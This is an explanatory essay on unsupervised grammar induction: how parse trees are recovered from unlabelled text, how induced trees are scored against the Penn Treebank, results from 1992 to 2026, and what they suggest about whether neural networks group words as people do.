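# Do neural networks group things as people do? The evidence from grammar induction

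## What grammar induction is and why it tests whether models share human concepts

Grammar induction, also called unsupervised parsing, is the attempt to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from text without syntactic labels. A program receives a large collection of sentences and has to work out which words belong together. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", for example, "in September" is a unit and "payrolls fell in" is not. Linguists have parsed many of the same sentences by hand, so researchers can measure how closely the program's groupings match human ones.

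People have worked on the problem since at least the late 1970s, for several reasons. Hand-parsed text is slow and expensive to produce, and most languages have none. Many linguists also held that the sentences a child hears contain too little information to determine a grammar, so much of it must be innate. A program that recovered grammar from sentences alone would count against that position, and Klein and Manning drew this conclusion from their own results in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*. The Stanford NLP Group, on an undated project page, described the problem as a classic challenge for artificial intelligence, since nearly all humans master the task early in life and computers at the time could not.

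The same record bears on whether a network that learns from raw data will group things as people do. Anyone who hopes to oversee an AI system by finding human concepts such as deception in its internal activations needs the network's groupings to match ours at least roughly. For most concepts this is hard to test, because nobody has marked every instance in the data, and people might not agree on the marking if they tried. Syntax is easier to test because linguists have spent decades working out its categories and have applied them to millions of words of text. The learner does not see their analyses during training, and afterwards researchers can count how many of its groupings match the linguists'. Shen (2022), in *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, recommends unsupervised parsing as a way to examine how closely model-induced structures correspond to human-annotated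 ones.

The learner is not always fully independent of the human analysis it is scored against. Klein and Manning's systems mostly learned from sequences of part-of-speech tags (noun, verb, preposition and so on) that human annotators had assigned, so their input already contained some of that analysis.

### Constituents, dependencies and treebanks

A constituent is a run of words that linguists treat as one unit. Their simplest test for one is substitution. If one short word can replace the whole run, the run is probably a constituent. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", "they" can replace "Factory payrolls", "then" can replace "in September", and "did" can replace "fell in September". No single word can replace "payrolls fell in". Constituents can nest but never partly overlap, so together they form a parse tree, which can be written with brackets: [[Factory payrolls] [fell [in September]]].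 Linguists also label the brackets as noun phrase, verb phrase and so on, but research on grammar induction is mostly about where the brackets go.

A dependency is a link between a word and the word it modifies or completes, which linguists call its head. Every word has exactly one head. In the sample sentence, "Factory" depends on "payrolls", "payrolls" and "in" both depend on "fell", and "September" depends on "in". The main verb, "fell", depends on an artificial root. Dependencies suit languages with free word order, such as Czech, where the words of a phrase need not be next to each other.

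A treebank is a collection of sentences that trained annotators have parsed. The usual answer key for English is the Penn Treebank, especially its sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini's *The Penn Treebank*, the project ran from 1989 to 1996 and produced about 3 million words of text with a simple skeletal parse. An automatic parser called Fidditch first broke each sentence into fragments of structure, leaving unattached whatever it could not place with certainty. The annotators then joined the fragments and corrected the errors. The Penn Treebank contains no dependencies, so researchers derive them from its trees with automatic rules.

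### Scoring an induced tree

An induced tree is the structure that an unsupervised method produces for a sentence. To score it, researchers count the constituents it shares with the treebank's tree for that sentence. Precision is the share of the induced tree's constituents that are also in the treebank's tree, and recall is the share of the treebank tree's constituents that are also in the induced tree. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Researchers usually leave out single words and the whole sentence, because every tree includes them.

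The sample sentence, "Factory payrolls fell in September", comes from Klein and Manning's *Natural Language Grammar Induction using a Constituent-Context Model*. It has three constituents that count, which can be compared with the groups produced by two mechanical rules. The right-branching rule always splits off the first word and groups everything after it, which gives [Factory [payrolls [fell [in September]]]]. The left-branching rule always splits off the last word and groups everything before it.

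| Tree | Constituents that count | Shared with the treebank | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | Factory payrolls; fell in September; in September | | |
| Right-branching | payrolls fell in September; fell in September; in September | 2 of 3 | 67 |
| Left-branching | Factory payrolls; Factory payrolls fell; Factory payrolls fell in | 1 of 3 | 33 |

The right-branching rule scores 67 without using any information about English, since it brackets any five words the same way. The left-branching rule does no better than chance. There are fourteen ways to split five words repeatedly in two, and averaged over all fourteen, exactly one constituent in three matches the treebank.

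Precision and recall are equal here because both trees have the same number of constituents, but they usually differ. In a seven-token example from *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), the treebank tree has four constituents, the induced tree has six, and two match, so precision is 33, recall is 50 and F1 is about 40. Treebank trees tend to have fewer brackets because annotators left many phrases flat. The Penn Treebank gives no internal structure to "two hard drives", whereas a method that always splits phrases in two has to add a bracket, normally around "hard drives", which lowers its precision. Because of these extra brackets, no such method can score an F1 above 87.8 on short *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

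For dependencies, the measure is the attachment score, the percentage of words whose link matches the treebank's. A mechanical rule again provides a baseline. Making every word depend on the word to its right gets two of the five links in the sample sentence correct, for a score of 40. Ignoring the direction of the links raises the score to 80.

Results on real text match the worked example. Klein and Manning tested on about 7,500 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of ten words or fewer. Random trees scored 30.0, left-branching trees 22.2 and right-branching trees 60.0. Their model scored 66.9, and to their knowledge it was the first unsupervised system to beat the right-branching rule. Its score was about 37 points above that of random trees, but only about seven above that of the right-branching rule.

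It is debatable which comparison is fairer. Klein and Manning argued that a system can claim partial success without beating the right-branching baseline, since the rule exploits a systematic tendency of English that a learner has no prior reason to expect. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) makes the same argument. Results for other languages support this argument. In Klein and Manning's later paper, which differs slightly in scoring because it gives credit for the whole-sentence bracket, right-branching trees beat random ones by 27 points in English, about 8 in German and only 2 in Chinese. The right-branching score also depends on sentence length, and drops to 39.5 on full-length English sentences, according to *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019).

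The baseline still matters for the question of shared concepts, because a learner that had learned only that English tends to branch right would score about 60 F1 on short sentences without having anything like a noun phrase. Klein and Manning's breakdown by phrase type is more informative than the totals. The right-branching rule recovered 85.8% of verb phrases but only 38.3% of noun phrases, while their model recovered 66.3% of verb phrases and 83.8% of noun phrases. The two are seven points apart on F1 but recover quite different phrases, so an F1 score alone does not show which human categories a learner has found.

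### Three readings of the record

Researchers have interpreted these scores in three ways. The convergence view is that many kinds of learner settle on the same groupings because those groupings exist in the data. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more general version of this view, which applies to all learning. A second view is that a network trained to predict words forms whatever groupings help prediction, which may differ from the groupings linguists use. A third is that the induced trees may be sound and the treebank a poor standard for judging them.

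Doubts about this test date from its first successes. Klein and Manning pointed to earlier experiments in which researchers started from a linguistically reasonable grammar and trained it to assign higher probability to the text. The fit improved, but the parsing got worse. They also called the treebank a sometimes arbitrary and even inconsistent standard. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) describes the evaluation of unsupervised parsers as difficult and controversial, because different theories of syntax allow different analyses of the same sentence and the score counts only one as correct. By contrast, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) argues that if language models form abstractions similar to those linguists proposed, the linguists' abstractions may be the correct ones. The debate continues in *You Can't Fight in Here!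 This is BBS!* (2026), in which Futrell and Mahowald respond to 25 commentators on their claim that language models can inform linguistics.

The views imply different results. If groupings converge, models that predict better should produce trees closer to the treebank, and training runs that start from different random points should produce similar trees. If prediction favours groupings that differ from people's, a model's predictions can improve while its parse score stalls or falls. If the answer key is faulty, mismatches should cluster around constructions on which linguists disagree or for which annotators followed an arbitrary rule.

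### Intuition and convention in the answer key

Comparing a model's groupings with a treebank tests for human concepts only to the extent that the treebank captures them, and a treebank reflects a linguistic theory as well as people's shared intuition about how words group together. There is good evidence for the intuition. Levelt (1969) asked people to judge how closely pairs of words in a sentence were related, and when he clustered their judgements, the clusters closely matched the sentence's phrase structure.

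Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, used a less direct method. Without mentioning grammar or deletion, they told people that a man named John would say "she had" for "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for another sentence. With sentences built to have the same structure in both languages, native Chinese speakers removed a whole constituent 97% of the time in Chinese and 93% in English. Although the example also always removed a constituent, it did not make the answer obvious. A small network given only word properties and positions needed about 50 examples to match what people did after one. Liu and colleagues then rebuilt whole trees from many such deletions, and these trees overlapped with the treebank's more than expected by chance.

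A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), a blog post on the published version of the study, objects that the words in a constituent also tend to be related in meaning and to occur together often, so someone could pick out the most chunk-like run of words without representing the sentence as a nested tree. The objection seems fair against the claim that people represent the full tree, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that untrained people recognise many of the units that linguists mark.

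Other experiments fit the structures linguists propose less well. Abney (1991) describes studies in which people read sentences aloud or divided them where it felt natural, and reports that some psycholinguists concluded from such data that people's groupings differ from those structures. Phrase boundaries predicted the length of readers' pauses only moderately well.

The treebank's annotation partly reflects practical choices, as its creators acknowledged. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) did not intend to favour any one theory, but they had limited staff and needed a great deal of text, so they simplified the annotation where it saved time. For example, they left the inside of noun phrases unmarked. They also stopped requiring annotators to separate a verb's arguments (the phrases it needs to be complete) from optional additions,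 because annotators could not do so consistently. Taylor and colleagues recount many later attempts to find a reliable test for that distinction, after which the project gave up marking it in the structure of the tree. A learner that differs from the treebank on these points may have failed to learn an annotation convention rather than a human concept.

Syntax is also only one domain, and in one respect a favourable one, because people build sentences out of constituents, and this leaves traces in the simplest statistics of the text a learner trains on. Language Log's *Latent trees*, a post by the linguist Mark Liberman, illustrates this with counts from about a billion words of medical text. "Sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which correctly suggests the grouping [sickle cell] anemia. "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which suggests rat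 [bile duct]. A concept such as deception may not leave such regular traces. A high parse score would therefore be only weak evidence that models share concepts of that kind, but a persistently low score would be a reason to doubt that they do, unless flaws in the treebank explained it.

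## How syntax trees are recovered without labelled examples, and how well

The first attempts to learn grammars from unlabelled text failed almost completely. Current methods score about 70 F1 on full-length English sentences, where the right-branching rule scores 39.5 and a method that always splits phrases in two can reach at most 84.3. These methods rely on different evidence that a run of words forms a unit, and researchers build different amounts of linguistic knowledge into them. A method that starts from linguists' criteria should agree with linguists more often, but that agreement is weaker evidence about which groupings a learner would find alone.

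### Fitting a grammar to text

The oldest approach fits a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) to a corpus. A PCFG is a set of rewrite rules with probabilities. One rule might rewrite a sentence as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another might rewrite a noun as "payrolls". The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees. The learner starts with arbitrary symbols instead of categories such as noun phrase. Training adjusts the rule probabilities to make the corpus as probable as possible, in the hope that the symbols will come to stand for real phrases.

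Twenty words can form about 1.8 billion different binary trees, so adding up their probabilities one by one is impractical. The inside-outside algorithm, which J. K. Baker published in 1979, works on spans of words instead. For each span and each symbol A, it computes an inside probability β, which is the probability that A produces exactly those words. For a single word, this is the probability of the rule that rewrites A as that word. For a longer span, from word i to word j, the algorithm adds up every way of splitting the span in two:

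β(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × β(B, i, k) × β(C, k+1, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols B and C and all split points k. The algorithm starts with the shortest spans and reuses their values for longer ones, so a twenty-word sentence requires values for only 210 spans. The value for the start symbol over the whole sentence is the sentence's total probability.

The outside probability covers the words around the span. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities and dividing by the probability of the sentence gives the chance that A covers that span. Similar products give the expected number of times each rule is used across the corpus. The algorithm then resets each rule's probability to its share of the expected uses of its left-hand symbol, and repeats the calculation. The probability of the corpus never falls from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a local optimum,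 where no small change improves the grammar even though a very different one would fit better.

Carroll and Charniak's *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora* (1992) showed two ways that learning a grammar without labelled examples can go wrong. They began with a toy corpus of five sentences, written as word classes: "verb", "noun verb", "verb noun", "determiner noun verb" and "verb determiner noun". They expected a grammar that groups a determiner with its noun, as in "the dog". The algorithm instead learned one in which the determiner and the noun attach separately to the verb, so "the dog" is not a unit. Both grammars give each of the five sentences a probability of 0.2, so fit to the data does not favour the human grouping. After six rounds the algorithm had eliminated every rule that belonged to neither grammar, and after another fourteen it had reached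 the unintended one.

For a larger experiment, Carroll and Charniak generated about 10,000 words from a small hand-written grammar, so they knew the correct answer. This time the correct grammar fit better than the one the algorithm found, at 1.220 bits per word against 1.245. The algorithm missed it because it had stopped at a local optimum. They then tried 300 random starting points and got 300 different grammars, none of them correct. In a second experiment they banned certain combinations in advance, such as a verb inside a pronoun's phrase. Six such bans were enough for the algorithm to recover the correct grammar from sentences of at most fifteen words, although the language was artificial and had only eight word classes.

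Klein and Manning later tried a similar grammar on real news text, with all rules equally probable at the start. It scored 40.9 on short sentences, better than random trees but far below the right-branching rule. They suspected that the algorithm made poor use of context. Early in training, it often assigns a common noun phrase to some symbol, but little pushes it to assign other noun phrases to the same symbol, even when they occur in the same positions. Some newer methods still depend on their starting point. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026), runs of a single model range in quality from 0.01 to 1.00.

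### Scoring spans by their contexts

Klein and Manning's constituent-context model of 2002 has no symbols or rewrite rules. It describes each span by the sequence of word classes inside it and by the word classes on either side. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", the span "in September" is a preposition and a noun, with a past-tense verb before it and the end of the sentence after it. Every sequence and every context has a weight λ, and a tree is more probable when its spans have high weights:

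P(tree | sentence) ∝ exp(Σ (λ_sequence + λ_context))

Training alternates between parsing and counting. All weights start at zero, so the first trees are random. The program counts how often each sequence and each context belongs to a constituent in those trees, then divides each count by the total number of times that sequence or context occurs. A correction keeps the weights of rare sequences and contexts close to zero. The program then finds the best tree for each sentence under the new weights and counts again. The results settle after four to eight rounds.

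Random trees can lead to good ones partly because single words always count as constituents. "They" is a constituent wherever it occurs, which raises the weight of the position between the start of a sentence and a verb. Longer sequences that occur in that position, such as a determiner and a noun, then gain weight too. Klein and Manning noted that most long constituents have a short equivalent of this kind, which is also why the linguists' substitution test works. Their model learns this regularity from counts, which supports the convergence view to some extent, although human annotators supplied the word classes in those counts.

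The model handles long, rare constructions poorly, because it can classify them only by their contexts. Klein and Manning also trained and tested it on the same sentences, although it did not see the trees. On ATIS, a set of transcribed spoken enquiries about air travel, the model scored 50.3 and the right-branching rule 42.9. This test on a different kind of text makes it less likely that the result depended on using the same sentences for both training and testing.

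### Linking words to their heads

In *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (2004), Klein and Manning turned to dependencies. Their dependency model with valence generates a sentence outward from its main verb. Each head produces dependents on one side and then on the other. Before each dependent, the model either stops or continues, with a probability that depends on the head's word class, the side, and whether the head already has a dependent there. If it continues, it draws the next dependent's word class with a probability that depends on the head's class and the side. Each dependent then produces its own dependents in the same way.

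A word's valence is the number of dependents it takes. Because the stopping probability changes after the first dependent, the model can learn that a verb usually has one subject on its left and seldom a second. Klein and Manning fitted the probabilities with a version of the inside-outside algorithm, starting from a guess that favoured links between nearby words. On short English sentences, 43.2% of the model's links matched the treebank's, compared with 33.6% for the rule that makes every word depend on the word to its right. Klein and Manning also combined this model with the constituent-context model by multiplying their probabilities. The combination scored 77.6 F1 on constituents, compared with 71.9 for the constituent-context model alone under the same, slightly more generous scoring.

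Many later systems also started from hand-assigned word classes, and most of them induced dependencies. Other researchers looked for constraints that would make PCFGs learnable from words alone. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2018) based its constraint on the limits of human memory. People struggle with sentences such as "The cart the horse the man bought pulled broke" because they have to keep several unfinished phrases in mind at once. The depth-bounded grammar gives zero probability to any tree that needs more than a fixed number of unfinished phrases. It matched or beat other systems of the time on news text and on speech to children, and it used its labels consistently in a test of how well they picked out noun phrases. Because the constraint comes from psychology rather than a theory of grammar, it assumes less about the grammar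 to be learned than a list of banned rules does.

### Neural grammars

Kim, Dyer and Rush returned in 2019 to the old objective of making the corpus as probable as possible, but used a neural network to compute the rule probabilities. In their neural PCFG, each symbol A has a vector w, and each pair of symbols B and C has a vector u. The probability of a rule depends on how well the two vectors match:

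P(A → B C) = exp(u_BC · w_A) / Σ exp(u_B′C′ · w_A)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible pairs, so the probabilities for A add up to one. In an ordinary PCFG each probability is a separate number, but in the neural version many rules share the same vectors, so evidence about one rule also affects others. Both versions use the same calculation over spans.

The neural PCFG learns from raw words, so it has to find word classes as well as phrases. It scored 50.8 on full-length sentences. Kim, Dyer and Rush also introduced the compound PCFG, which adds a vector for each sentence so that rule probabilities can vary between sentences. This loosens the assumption that the contents of a phrase depend only on its label, and it raised the score to 55.2.

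Larger grammars improved on this, but their full rule tables would be enormous. A neural PCFG with 30 phrase symbols and 60 word-class symbols has 243,000 binary rules, and one with 4,096 and 8,192 would have about 600 billion. One solution approximates the table with far fewer numbers. Another assumes that a phrase's left and right parts are independent once its label is known. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, list scores of 64.1 for a grammar of the first type with 4,500 phrase symbols and 65.1 for one of the second type with 4,096. The second score may be too high. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, reran that grammar five times with its public code and got an average of 59.7.

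Yamaki and colleagues kept the large grammar but replaced most of the network that scores its rules with circular correlation. This fixed mathematical operation combines the vectors of a parent and a child, and its result changes if the two swap places. The new grammar scored 64.6 with 99.94% fewer parameters for scoring rules. Operations that ignore the order of parent and child scored 12 to 14 points lower, so much of the benefit seems to come from building in the distinction between a phrase and its parts. This is an assumption about grammars in general, not about English.

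Park and Kim asked why neural grammars need thousands of symbols. They found that many symbols in a neural PCFG end up with nearly identical rules, so most of the extra capacity is wasted. They made several changes to prevent this, and their final grammar scored 70.2 with only 90 phrase symbols. However, most of the gain came from steering training towards trees that three earlier unsupervised parsers had produced for the same sentences. With 30 phrase symbols and no such guidance, their revised grammar scored 46.2, below the ordinary neural PCFG. With guidance it scored 69.4, but the ordinary neural PCFG scored 68.3 with the same guidance.

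### Reading trees out of pretrained models

The methods described so far train a model to find trees. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, looked for trees in general-purpose language models without training them further. This tests more directly how a network groups words on its own, because nothing in the design of these models requires them to build trees.

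The method measures how much each pair of neighbouring words differs inside the model. It compares either their internal vectors or their attention patterns, the sets of weights that determine how much a word's representation draws on every other word in the sentence. It then splits the sentence where the difference is largest, and splits each part in the same way until only single words remain. If "payrolls" and "fell" differ more than any other neighbours in the sample sentence, the first split separates "Factory payrolls" from "fell in September". Kim and colleagues took the idea of a "syntactic distance" between neighbouring words from earlier language models, but replaced those models' parsing step, which favours right-branching trees, with one that lacks that bias.

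The study tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. The smaller XLNet scored highest, at 40.1, and attention patterns usually worked better than vectors. Random trees scored 18.1, and the same method applied to an untrained XLNet scored about 20, so pretraining accounts for roughly half of the score. The right-branching rule scores almost the same as XLNet but produces quite different trees. XLNet's trees contained 56% of the treebank's noun phrases and 68% of its adverb phrases, against 24% and 38% for the rule, but only 26% of its verb phrases, against 71% for the rule. Adding a mild preference for right-branching splits raised the score to 48.3, mostly through better recall of verb phrases and subordinate clauses.

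These scores depend partly on human labels, because Kim and colleagues used treebank trees from a validation set to select the best layer, attention pattern and distance measure for each model. The models are also old. *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test of a slightly newer model, GPT-4o-mini, which was asked to write out the brackets and scored 36 in English and 12 in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so this result is a poor guide to how current models would do. It could also have scored poorly because it had trouble with the bracket format, not because it lacked the groupings themselves.

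### Automating the linguist's tests

Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, automated the procedure that linguists themselves use. Their program changes a sentence in eight ways and asks a neural network whether each result is grammatical. For the span "the london market" in "by midday, the london market was in full retreat", the changes include:

- replacing the span with "it", "ones" or "did so", as in "by midday, it was in full retreat";
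- moving it to the front or the end, as in "the london market, by midday, was in full retreat";
- joining it to a copy of itself with "and";
- putting it in focus, as in "it was the london market that by midday was in full retreat".

Replacing "market was in" with "it" would instead give "by midday, the london it full retreat", which should fail.

Cao and colleagues judged grammaticality with a version of RoBERTa, which they trained to distinguish five million real news sentences from corrupted ones. They made the corrupted sentences by shuffling, swapping, dropping or moving words, or by generating sentences with a simple word-pair model. Each span's score is the average probability that its eight altered sentences are grammatical. The program then selects the binary tree whose spans have the highest total score.

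At this stage the parser scored 48.2. Each test used alone, with each span judged separately, scored only between 11 and 21. The "and" test, for example, accepted almost half of the spans that are not constituents. Combining the tests and requiring the spans to form a tree removed many of these errors.

Cao and colleagues then refined the grammaticality network by treating the trees it produced as provisional answers. They adjusted it to accept the altered sentences for spans in those trees and reject those for other spans, produced new trees, and repeated the process. The average score rose to 62.8, but the network became a general detector of constituents and no longer assessed grammaticality as a speaker would. In ordinary English, "did so" can replace only verb phrases. Before refinement, the "did so" test accepted 48% of verb phrases and 17% of prepositional phrases. Afterwards it accepted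 71% and 73%.

This method has more linguistics built in than the others, as Cao and colleagues acknowledged. It learns which sentences are acceptable, but people supplied the idea that words form a unit if the sentence stays acceptable when they are replaced or moved. Its score is good evidence that a network trained on text can be used to apply linguists' tests, but weaker evidence that the network would group words that way without those tests.

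### Paraphrases and combined parsers

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each sentence many times and recorded which runs of words survived intact. If "Factory payrolls fell in September" becomes "In September there was a fall in factory payrolls", then "factory payrolls" and "in September" survive but "payrolls fell in" does not. A run of words scores highly if it often survives in paraphrases of its own sentence but seldom occurs in the same role elsewhere in the corpus. They then trained neural PCFGs both to favour trees made up of high-scoring runs and to give the corpus a high probability.

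This training raised English scores by an average of 13 points across five types of grammar, compared with training on probability alone, and the best grammar scored 66.9 on the test set. Yamaki and colleagues applied the same training to their own grammar and raised its score from 64.6 to 68.1. In both cases, part of the evidence comes from a large language model trained on far more text than the treebank contains, so these grammars are no longer learning from the corpus alone.

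Combining parsers also raises scores. *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shayegh, Cao and colleagues, 2023) used seven unsupervised parsers, including the neural and compound PCFGs and the constituency-test parser. For each sentence, it counted how many parsers proposed each span and selected the tree with the highest total count. The combined trees averaged 70.4, while the best single parser averaged 62.9. Since the parsers make different errors, a span that several propose is more likely to be in the treebank.

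Shayegh and colleagues also combined the best run of each parser, and the combined trees scored 71.9. They then trained a recurrent neural network grammar, a language model that builds a tree as it predicts words, on those trees and let it continue learning from unlabelled text. The grammar scored 72.8, but finding the best runs requires labelled sentences. With the worst run of each parser, the same procedure gave 70.0.

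### Scores from 1992 to 2026

The table lists the main results for English. The full-length scores are for the standard Penn Treebank test set of about 2,400 sentences, without punctuation. Most of these scores are averages over several training runs.

| Year | Method | Test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | PCFG, inside-outside algorithm | Artificial language | No score; 0 of 300 grammars correct |
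| 2002 | Left-branching rule | Up to ten words | 22.2 |
| 2002 | Random trees | Up to ten words | 30.0 |
| 2002 | PCFG, inside-outside algorithm | Up to ten words | 40.9 |
| 2002 | Right-branching rule | Up to ten words | 60.0 |
| 2002 | Constituent-context model | Up to ten words | 66.9 |
| | Left-branching rule | Full length | 8.7 |
| | Random trees | Full length | 18.1 |
| | Right-branching rule | Full length | 39.5 |
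| 2019 | Neural PCFG | Full length | 50.8 |
| 2019 | Compound PCFG | Full length | 55.2 |
| 2020 | Attention patterns in XLNet | Full length | 40.1 |
| 2020 | Constituency tests | Full length | 62.8 |
| 2022 | PCFG with 4,500 phrase symbols | Full length | 64.1 |
| 2023 | PCFG with 4,096 phrase symbols | Full length | 65.1 |
| 2023 | Seven parsers combined | Full length | 70.4 |
| 2023 | Best runs combined, then a new model trained on the result | Full length | 72.8 |
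| 2024 | PCFG trained with paraphrases | Full length | 66.9 |
| 2025 | PCFG guided by three other parsers | Full length | 70.2 |
| 2026 | Holographic PCFG | Full length | 64.6 |
| 2026 | Holographic PCFG trained with paraphrases | Full length | 68.1 |
| | Best possible binary trees | Full length | 84.3 |

The 2002 and 2024 results are not comparable, although both scores are 66.9. Klein and Manning used sentences of at most ten words, gave their model word classes assigned by annotators, and tested it on its training sentences. Chen and colleagues used raw words and tested their grammar on new sentences of any length. The 2002 model scored about 7 points higher than the right-branching rule did on its own test sentences, and the 2024 grammar scored about 27 points higher on its own.

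Most results for single grammars from before 2025 have now been surpassed. Yamaki and colleagues describe their 68.1 as the state of the art, but their comparison omits Park and Kim's 70.2. The two scores are not directly comparable, though, because Park and Kim's grammar learned partly from the trees of three other parsers. That makes it closer to a combination of parsers than to a grammar that learns from text alone. The combined parsers of 2023 still have the highest score overall.

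Progress looks slower among grammars that learn from the corpus without the help of paraphrases, other parsers' trees or linguists' tests. Their scores rose from 55.2 in 2019 to about 65 in 2023. The 2026 score of 64.6 is no higher, although it varies less between runs. These results are the most direct evidence of what a learner finds by itself. A score of 65 is well above that of every mechanical rule, but almost 20 points below that of the best possible binary trees.

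The size of the remaining gap also depends on which supervised parser is used for comparison. Cao and colleagues report that a recurrent neural network grammar trained on binary versions of the treebank's own trees scores 71.9 on the same test, or 72.8 with further training on unlabelled text. Park and Kim guided their grammar with treebank trees instead of induced ones and got 73.7. The best unsupervised results almost match these scores. But standard supervised parsers do much better. One from 2018 has an F1 of 95, according to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), even though that measure also requires the correct label for each phrase. Such parsers can leave phrases flat, as the treebank does, so the ceiling of 84.3 does not apply to them.

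Some of the shortfall in unsupervised scores may come from the limits of these particular models rather than from a tendency to group words differently. A grammar scores only 73.7 even with the linguists' trees to guide it, and 70.2 without them, so better evidence alone would remove little of the disagreement. A stronger model might match the treebank more closely or show that its groupings really do differ.

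### Other languages

Most scores for other languages are between 40 and 55, but raw scores are misleading because the maximum possible score for binary trees varies widely. Annotators of the German treebank left many phrases flat, so even perfect binary trees would score only 56.7, compared with 91.1 in Korean. The table compares Park and Kim's grammar with the better of the two branching rules and with the maximum that Yamaki and colleagues calculated for each language.

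| Language | Better branching rule | Park and Kim's grammar | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.7 | 48.7 | 56.7 | 86% |
| English | 39.5 | 70.2 | 84.3 | 83% |
| Hungarian | 13.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 | 75% |
| Basque | 17.9 | 46.3 | 63.2 | 73% |
| Polish | 34.2 | 45.7 | 63.8 | 72% |
| French | 26.4 | 51.4 | 72.1 | 71% |
| Hebrew | 30.0 | 49.5 | 81.1 | 61% |
| Chinese | 20.0 | 46.6 | 81.1 | 57% |
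| Swedish | 30.4 | 34.4 | 64.4 | 53% |
| Korean | 19.2 | 42.3 | 91.1 | 46% |

The grammar does about as well in German as in English by this measure, although its German score is more than 20 points lower. It does poorly in Korean and Chinese. It beats both branching rules in every language, and by at least 28 points in German, Hungarian and Basque, where neither rule scores above 18. The English results are therefore not just a product of English word order.

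Other methods do better in some of these languages. Chen and colleagues' paraphrase-trained grammars scored 53.9 in Chinese, 54.4 in French and 47.8 in German. Yamaki and colleagues' grammar, trained without paraphrases, scored about 10 points higher than Park and Kim's in Swedish (44.6) but about 13 points lower in Basque (33.7). Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that each method's assumptions suit some languages better than others. English may also have an advantage because researchers develop their methods on it. Yamaki and colleagues, for instance, tuned their settings on the English Penn Treebank and applied them unchanged to the other ten languages.

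Yamaki and colleagues' highest score outside English was 59.5, in Japanese, where the ceiling is 76.5. Japanese is normally written without spaces, so parsers usually receive text that a person or another program has already divided into morphemes, the smallest meaningful units. When they trained their grammar on single characters instead, it scored 58.9, so at least in this case a learner could recover nearly as much of the sentence structure without being given the morphemes. The grammar also grouped together the characters of 74% of the morphemes longer than one character. The rival grammar with 4,096 phrase symbols dropped from 58.1 to 44.7 under the same change.

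## The case that models and people arrive at the same groupings

Grammars learned from raw English text alone now match linguists' analyses far more often than random trees do. On the convergence view, this is because phrases are real patterns in the text, and a capable learner will find them whether or not it resembles a person. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make a similar case for concepts in general. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. Engineers can also graft part of one network onto another and get a working model, which would be surprising if the two had little in common. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is "the default outcome to at least a large extent".

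### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most general version of this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It has three parts:

- Most things in the world have a short summary that contains everything about them that matters far away.
- People's everyday concepts are mostly these summaries.
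- Many kinds of learner, including neural networks, settle on roughly the same summaries.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explained the idea with a water bottle. A bottle contains about 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone who wants to pick it up or pack it in a bag needs little else. The exact motion of each particle makes almost no difference to anything outside the bottle.

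"Far away" here means separated from the bottle by many nested shells, which is more precise than physical distance. Things interact directly only with their neighbours, so any effect the bottle has on the rest of the room must pass through every shell, and noise destroys some information on the way. Wentworth proved, in what he calls the telephone theorem, that the only information that still matters many shells out is information that passes from shell to shell almost perfectly intact. The bottle's position survives in this way, but the jiggling of its particles does not. The shells can also extend through time, so "far away" can mean "much later".

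Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, extend this reasoning to science and language. A gas has too many molecules to track, but the law PV = nRT relates its pressure, volume, amount and temperature without describing any single molecule. Words such as "tree", "pencil" and "apple" refer to clusters of similar things, and anyone who knows the cluster can predict much about a new member.

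The telephone theorem is about the world, and Wentworth acknowledged in the interview that his mathematics did not yet cover learners. He expects learners to converge because most of them need to predict or influence things at a distance, and they can use only the information that survives over that distance. He also conceded that good performance does not guarantee shared concepts. A system could scramble its input, compute on what looks like noise, unscramble the result and still behave optimally. He expects real learners to avoid this because training favours solutions that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change slightly.

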